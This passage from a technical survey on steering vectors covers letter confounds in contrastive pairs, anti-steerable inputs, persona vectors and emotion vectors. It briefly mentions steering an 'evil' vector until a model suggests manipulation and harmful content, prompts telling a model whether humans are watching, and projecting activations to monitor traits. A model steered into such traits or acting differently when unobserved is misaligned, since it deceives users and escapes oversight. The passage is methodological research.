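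### The letter confound

The two prompts in each pair differ in the behaviour they show and in their last letter. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations along principal components and found that the activations always separated by letter, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

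Let λ be the activation for A minus the activation for B, and δ the difference due to behaviour. If the wanted answer is A, the difference vector is δ + λ. If it is B, the vector is δ − λ. When a fraction q of the questions have the wanted answer at A, the average is

q(δ + λ) + (1 − q)(δ − λ) = δ + (2q − 1)λ

The letter plays the same role here as polarity did in the true and false statements. The angles in the table assume that λ is perpendicular to δ and three times as long.

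| Wanted answer at A | Letter term in the average | Angle between average and δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0° |
| 55% | 0.1λ | 17° |
| 60% | 0.2λ | 31° |
| 80% | 0.6λ | 61° |
| 100% | λ | 72° |

A modest imbalance matters if the letters differ much more than the behaviours do, and adding questions with the same imbalance does not help. Assigning the letters by coin toss makes the letter term small but not zero. Over N questions, its expected squared length is |λ|²/N, so its typical length is about 0.06|λ| for 290 questions and 0.03|λ| for 1,000. With the lengths assumed in the table, letter terms of these sizes tilt the average by about 10 and 5 degrees, respectively.

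Splitting the questions exactly in half removes the letter effect λ if it is the same for every question. If it varies, a researcher can use each question twice, once with the options in each order, so that the effect largely cancels within each question. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this by averaging differences with the same meaning over the two orders.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), vectors extracted with the options in fixed places mostly captured which option to choose, regardless of its meaning. The paper takes vectors from just before the model answers, then changes how the answers map to the options and measures the effect of steering. Averaged over four models, three contrasts and five new mappings, the effect on the probability margin was 0.218 when scored by the original option index and 0.017 when scored by meaning.

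Taking the vector at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, cut the index effect to 0.004. The effect by meaning also fell, to 0.007, so removing the confound this way did not reveal a strong vector for the behaviour.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced which letter was the wanted answer and looked at the effect of steering on each question separately. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, many about a model's opinions and personality. Some datasets offer "Yes" and "No" as the options, so they also balanced which word was the wanted answer.

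Tan and colleagues calculate steerability from logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They subtract the logit of the unwanted answer letter from that of the wanted one at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these points. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the wanted answer less likely, and they call such inputs anti-steerable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure.

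In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. The letter of the wanted answer often predicted which inputs these were. Steering worked better when the wanted answer was B in one dataset about corrigibility, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. Across datasets, steering did not generally favor either letter, but it tended to work better towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases explained a large share of the variation between inputs in some datasets and little of it in others.

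Balancing the training pairs can't guarantee that the vector affects both letters equally. Suppose that adding the vector raises the logit difference by c because of the behaviour, and also raises the logit of A relative to B by ρ. The total effect is

- c + ρ if the wanted answer is A
- c − ρ if the wanted answer is B

With c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the effects are 1.3 and −0.3. The average over a balanced test set is 0.5, so steering appears to work even though half of the inputs move the wrong way. This would also produce two clusters of inputs, which Tan and colleagues often saw in datasets with low steerability.

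The letter preference ρ can exist even if λ has cancelled completely, because ρ depends on how later layers respond to the vector. The usual corrections for a model that favours one letter don't remove ρ, because they shift the model's answers by a fixed amount, while ρ is a difference in how much the answers change.

A score that treats both letters alike can hide the problem. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses the probability of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one, so the result does not depend on which letter is wanted. This is sensible for measuring c, but a researcher would have to report results for A and B separately to detect ρ.

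### Transfer to other prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors built under one set of instructions work under another. They built vectors with a neutral system prompt, which describes a helpful, honest and concise assistant, and applied them with user messages that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, for example by telling the model that humans are or are not watching it. In other tests, they built the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it with a user message that discouraged it, or the reverse.

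Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, steering was weaker with the new prompts, especially in Qwen.

Transfer was somewhat worse when the two prompts made the unsteered model behave differently. The rank correlation between this difference in behaviour and transfer success was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The difference in behaviour correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity of the vectors, at −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. The template interaction α_t thus seems to be largest between prompts that change what the model does. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem for practical use, since people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

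Steerability was also similar across models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The models may represent the same behaviours in similar ways, but some datasets may also describe a single behaviour poorly. If the "wanted" answers in a dataset reflect several traits, their activation differences will point in different directions in any model.

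### Changing the prompt format

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests whether better training prompts make steering more reliable. It uses 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, and varies three parts of the prompt:

- **Answer letter.** The researchers either add the letter and read the activation there, or leave it out and read the last token before the answer.
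- **Instruction.** They may tell the model to show the behaviour in one member of the pair and to avoid it in the other.
- **Examples.** They may put five answered questions before the real one, with answers that show the behaviour or its opposite.

A pair needs at least one of these differences, which leaves seven combinations. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well on average. Part of the variation comes from where the researchers read the activation, because a model about to choose a letter is predicting a different next token than one that has just read a letter.

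None of the formats eliminated anti-steerable inputs, which made up between 29% and 43% of all inputs, depending on the format, and between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. The test questions always used the original method's format, which could have favoured vectors built in the same way.

Braun's thesis, which extends this work, compared the formats across datasets and across individual inputs. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others, and correlations were above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. Correlations across individual inputs were much more mixed, and those for the vector built only from five examples were often negative. Two vectors with the same average success can therefore fail on different inputs.

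Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data probably cannot fix it. The evidence for the second conclusion is limited because all seven formats used the same questions, and changing the format could not correct a dataset that mixes several behaviours.

### Agreement among the differences

A researcher can often predict whether a steering vector will work before using it, by computing the cosine similarity between each difference vector and the average of all the difference vectors, then taking the mean. Across the 36 datasets, a higher mean similarity was associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

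The additive model shows what this number measures. Let m be everything that the differences share, and σ² the expected squared length of the part that varies from pair to pair. With many pairs the average is close to m, and a typical difference has length √(|m|² + σ²). The cosine similarity between the two is then about

|m| / √(|m|² + σ²)

Braun also divided the lengths of the individual differences by the length of their average. This ratio is roughly the inverse of the cosine. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, which implies cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. The squared length of the varying part is therefore about three times that of the shared part in the best datasets and more than fifteen times in the worst. The individual differences were about equally long in relative terms across datasets, so the main problem seems to be disagreement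 in direction rather than uneven length.

High agreement between the differences and their average m does not show that m represents only the behaviour, because m also contains every confound. Suppose the behaviour component δ has length 1 and the letter component λ has length 2, at right angles to δ. If the wanted answer is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, the average is δ, and each difference has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with it. If the wanted answer is always A, every difference is δ + λ, so agreement is perfect even though the vector mostly represents the letter.

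Instructions appear to have a similar effect. In most datasets, when prompts had instructions and no answer letter, vectors built from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from all 500, but steering did not improve. The instruction adds something common to all the differences, whether or not it helps to produce the behaviour.

As with word pairs, how the researcher matches the texts affects agreement but not the average. Comparisons of agreement are therefore safest between datasets with the same format and the same balance of answer letters.

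Datasets were also easier to steer when the two groups of activations were better separated along the steering vector. Braun measured this separation by projecting the activations onto the vector and dividing the distance between the group means by the spread within the groups. Other linear classifiers could separate the groups almost completely even in datasets that were hard to steer, so the activations contained the information that distinguishes the groups, but not mainly along the averaged direction.

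*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that agreement should be the better predictor because separation measures only movement along the steering direction, while parts of the activation at right angles to it can also help or hinder the behaviour. It also mentions earlier cases in which separation correlated little with steering results. In Braun's results, both measures correlate with steering success, but the results come from one model and cannot establish that either property causes steering to succeed.

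### Precise averages and unreliable effects

A shortage of pairs cannot explain most of the failures. Given the ratios above, an average of 250 pairs should have a cosine similarity with its long-run value of about 0.99 in the most steerable datasets and about 0.97 where the ratio is 4. A single difference has a cosine similarity with that value of only 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. Averaging estimates the mean effect precisely, but the model still represents the behaviour differently in each question.

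The output can also respond differently to the same vector. For a small change, the effect of adding v to input n is approximately

g_n · v

where g_n is the direction that raises the logit difference fastest on that input. Suppose that v is (2, 0), and that g_n is (1, 0) for two thirds of the inputs and (−0.5, 1) for the rest. The effects are 2 and −1. Their average is 1, but a third of the inputs move the wrong way. More training pairs can bring v closer to its long-run value of (2, 0), but they do not change g_n.

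The reported failure rates imply that the effects vary widely. If the effects in a dataset follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative, their standard deviation is about 2.3 times their mean. As long as the response stays linear, increasing the strength of the vector multiplies the mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so the failures get larger and remain just as frequent.

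*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) groups the prompts on which steering failed to produce the target output. The most common group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, contains prompts whose activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for those prompts. An interaction could produce the same result if the model encodes the concept along a different direction for those prompts. Another 10% to 27% of failures came from prompts where small changes to the activations had large and erratic consequences, and steering on these prompts had almost no reliable effect.

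## Opposed system prompts and the responses they produce

Researchers can also let the model write its own replies and take the activations from those, instead of adding an answer letter to a question. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. To find it, they compare replies written under two opposed system prompts, which are instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. The model writes a different text under each prompt, so the replies differ in much more than the trait.

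### Building a persona vector

The method starts from the name of a trait and a short description. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and several papers that reuse the method describe these steps:

1. A language model writes opposed pairs of system prompts and a set of questions. For impoliteness, one prompt asks for harsh replies and the other for polite ones. The questions do not ask for the trait directly. One question for evil asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
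2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and researchers discard replies that do not follow their prompt.
4. Researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each reply, average the replies in each group, and subtract the negative group's mean from the positive group's.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows the protocol of Chen and colleagues. It uses five phrasings of the instruction with each of 20 questions, which gives 100 replies per persona, and tests the vectors on 20 other questions. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, for 400 replies in all. It keeps positive replies that score above 50 and negative replies below 50.

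### Why the text no longer cancels

When the same statement follows honest and dishonest instructions, researchers can compare each token's activations under the two instructions. They can also closely match pairs of different sentences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs per personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax, and reads the activation at the last token.

Two replies to the wallet question offer no such match. The tenth token might be "return" in one and "cash" in the other. Researchers therefore average over each reply before they subtract. Write r₊ and r₋ for what the words of the two replies contribute to these averages. The difference vector is then

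(c₊ − c₋) + (r₊ − r₋)

plus interactions and noise. The main effect of the question still cancels, because both replies answer it. The contributions of the words cancel only as far as the two replies happen to use similar words.

In return, each reply follows its prompt, unlike a true statement after a dishonest instruction.

Researchers can get similar directions from a model that reads the replies but did not write them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for hundreds of roles, such as "jester" and "editor", from replies by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B. They then ran the same replies through the base version, which has had no chat training. For each role, the vectors from the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. A large component common to all roles could produce such high values, but the first three principal components, computed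 after subtracting the mean over roles, also matched well (0.93, 0.87 and 0.83).

### What averaging reduces

Sampled replies add a source of noise that fixed texts lack, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Let P be the number of prompt pairs, Q the number of questions and R the number of replies to each question under each prompt. With σ_s² for the variance due to sampling, the expected squared distance between the average and δ + κ is

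σ_α²/P + σ_β²/Q + σ_ε²/(PQ) + σ_s²/(PQR)

The table uses the earlier invented values of 4, 9 and 16 for the first three variances, and 20 for sampling.

| Prompt pairs | Questions | Replies to each | Pairs of replies | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1 | 200 | 1.205 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.115 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 400 | 0.715 |

Ten times as many replies reduce the error by about 7%, while twice as many prompt pairs reduce it by about 41%. Varied questions average out details such as wallets and neighbours, and repeated replies average out chance choices of wording, but only new prompts average out the peculiarities of individual prompts.

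The judge's filter can undo some of the cancellation. Suppose 8 of the 40 questions concern violence, and the model refuses to give evil answers to them. If researchers discard only the refusals, a fifth of the negative replies concern violence but none of the positive ones do. The difference then contains minus one fifth of the topic's main effect. Discarding both members of a pair whenever one fails the filter would keep the questions balanced.

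Refusals can also leave no positive responses to average. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so they had to take the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model.

### Differences that come with the trait

Length often changes with the persona. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a minimalist engineer persona shortened the code written by Anthropic's Opus by 1.15 standard deviations. GPT-5.5 wrote about 25% fewer characters with the same persona. Length affects the average because a 300-token reply includes activations from positions that a 100-token reply never reaches. Cutting both replies to the same number of tokens would remove this position effect, but not the difference between a brief answer and the start of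 a long one.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues that length is a mediator (a step through which the persona has its effect) rather than an outside confound. That is reasonable when measuring a persona's total effect. But if the question is whether a direction represents minimalism or just short replies, length is a confound even though the persona caused it. When the paper restricted the comparison to replies of similar length, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, some of the persona's effects shrank. Such matching can also remove part of the concept, as it would for "loquacious", a trait Zeng and colleagues study, because length is most of what that trait means.

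Tone raises the same problem. Of the many style vectors tested in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), those for formal tone, informal tone and bulleted lists were among the ten most effective in both models. If evil replies are always informal, an evil vector will probably contain some of the direction for informality.

Varying the prompts helps only if the accompanying feature varies too. If five prompts all describe a rude villain, rudeness remains in every difference. Adding a prompt for a courteous villain would begin to separate rudeness from evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during a model's training, and suggest that the two may be intertwined.

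They also varied the format of the text, building evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and narratives. Without steering, the average evil score across the three formats was 1.6 out of 100. The vectors raised it by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points, and a vector built from all three formats combined raised it by 12.4. The vectors were therefore not tied to the format they came from, though all three formats shared cruel content and vocabulary.

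### Monitoring and steering

Chen and colleagues use persona vectors to predict how strongly a model will express a trait before it replies. They project the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector, and a higher value predicts stronger expression. The length and wording of the reply can't directly affect this projection, because the model hasn't written the reply yet.

*Neural Transparency* tested a version of this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For each trait, another model wrote five system prompts at each of five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the projections for empathy, sociability, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination. These figures measure how well the projection tracks the level requested in the prompt, which is easier than predicting the model's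 behavior. The researchers also chose the layer that gave the best average fit.

The textbook describes how the evil vector's effect grows with steering strength. At 0.5 the model's advice is slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme and harmful content. Zeng and colleagues measured such effects for 53 traits in two models. The table gives the average gain, on a 100-point scale, from no steering to the greatest strength.

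| Kind of trait | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| General style and character | 19 (18 for gpt-oss-20b) | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Clinician | 17 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Both models already displayed all nine agent traits strongly, so the scores had little room to rise. The small gains at the bottom therefore do not show that those vectors were poor.

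A judge that scores replies cannot distinguish a change in character from a change in how the model talks. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction for risk-taking in four models. Some of its vectors came from descriptions of people's dispositions, including one made with Chen and colleagues' method and a "risk-seeking and bold" persona. The study measured the models' self-reports in questionnaires and their choices in two games that reward risk until a loss. The vectors from dispositions and personality profiles clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests, but behaviour in none of 40. A persona vector for boldness may therefore capture how a bold character describes itself without making the model act boldly.

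A vector's success at steering a behavior also doesn't show that it is the only direction that can. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles had 68% to 98% as much effect on sycophancy as a vector from contrastive activation addition, even though their cosine similarities with that vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value.

### Overlap between traits

If each trait has its own tone and vocabulary, vectors for traits with similar tone and vocabulary should overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) built ten vectors, one for each end of psychology's five main personality dimensions. The textbook reports only small similarities between dimensions, while the vectors for opposite ends of one dimension were strongly opposed (−0.843 for outgoing and solitary). *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that some trait vectors overlapped, such as those for agreeableness and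 openness.

Such overlap could come from the model's idea of personality, from the texts used to compute the vectors, or from both. An agreeable character in a story may well be open-minded too, and texts that show the two traits may also share a warm tone. Cosine similarities cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Lu and colleagues found overlap among a larger set of 240 traits. Four principal components explained 70% of the variance among the trait vectors in two models, and seven explained the same share in a third. The first component ran from traits such as "calm" and "conscientious" to traits such as "flippant" and "bitter". Lu and colleagues interpret this component as similarity to the model's default character, the helpful Assistant.

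Opposed prompts can easily introduce this component because often, as with the honesty instructions, only one of the two requires the model to depart from its default behavior. *BILLY* (2025) contrasts professional roles with a neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", so every pair includes this departure by design.

Making trait vectors perpendicular removes the overlap between them, but *Activation-Space Personality Steering* does this only for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. It reports that removing all the overlap impairs the model's ability to respond meaningfully to steering. Some of the overlap therefore seems to belong to the traits themselves.

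### Subtracting a mean over many concepts

Some studies replace the opposite of a concept with an average over many concepts, which also works for concepts without a natural opposite. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 in total. They averaged each emotion's activations from the 50th token onwards, where the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the mean over all the emotions.

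Suppose the average activation for emotion k is g + c_k, where g is everything the stories have in common and c_k is specific to the emotion. Subtracting the overall mean gives

(g + c_k) − (g + c̄) = c_k − c̄

This cancels the baseline, the style of short stories and the main effects of the topics, since every emotion has the same topics, but not anything that accompanies one emotion in particular. If sad stories often contain funerals, the sadness vector still partly represents funerals.

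The subtraction also removes c̄, the average emotion, along with whatever all emotions share, such as the presence of emotion. A happiness vector may therefore separate happy stories from sad ones but not from unemotional ones.

The result also depends on which emotions are on the list. Suppose pleasantness is 1 for happiness and −1 for sadness, anger and fear. The mean is −0.5, so subtracting it leaves 1.5 for happiness and −0.5 for the others. Adding more unpleasant emotions would make happiness look more pleasant and the others closer to neutral, with no change in the model.

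*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) instead subtracts the mean of the other seven emotions in a set of eight. This changes only the length of the vector. With K emotions, average activations a_k and overall mean ā,

a_k − (Kā − a_k)/(K − 1) = K/(K − 1) · (a_k − ā)

so with eight emotions each vector is 8/7 as long and points the same way.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) takes six versions of each scenario that differ in emotion, subtracts their mean activation from each version, and then averages over scenarios. If every scenario has all six versions, the result equals the difference between each emotion's mean and the overall mean. If some versions are missing, subtracting within each scenario still removes the scenario's main effect. The resulting vectors produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of test cases. The paper takes this as confirmation that the vectors are independent of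 context, but a vector that contained some context could also steer successfully.

### Removing directions found in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that unrelated features could still influence their emotion vectors. To reduce this, they ran emotionally neutral texts through the model, applied PCA to the activations, and kept enough components to explain 50% of the variance. They then removed those components from each emotion vector. If the columns of U are the components, the new vector is

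v′ = v − UUᵀv

The components capture the main ways neutral texts differ, which could include topic, syntax and formality. This step removes everything along the chosen directions, including any part of the concept that lies there, whereas subtracting a mean removes only one fixed vector.

In the table, the first coordinate is the direction found in neutral text. The angles are between the estimated vector and the true concept.

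| Concept | Confound | Vector before removal | Angle before | Vector after removal | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (2, 0) | (3, 4) | 23° | (0, 4) | 14° |
| (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | 8° | (0, 4) | 37° |

Removal helps in the first row and hurts in the second, although the final vector is the same. This could happen with real emotions if, for example, calm texts are more formal than angry ones and formality is part of how the model represents calm. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* warns that removal may discard information about sentiment. Removal is also likely to miss confounds that rarely occur in neutral text, such as weeping or funerals.

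The result also depends on which texts count as neutral. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses 40 neutral stories, and *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses 250. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) constructs its own neutral texts because Sofroniew and colleagues had not published theirs. It also keeps the original vectors so readers can see where the removal affects the results.

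There is little evidence yet that removal improves the vectors much. In *Reading Between The Lines*, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average for new stories after removal, compared with 12 by chance. This shows that the final vectors carry information about emotion, but not how much removal contributed. Sofroniew and colleagues report that removal smoothed out some fluctuations from token to token, but that their main findings also held with the original vectors. They add that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

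To test whether the emotion readings depended on superficial features, they again used nearly fixed text. In one template, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The readings changed with the danger, although the wording, tone and length of the message hardly changed.
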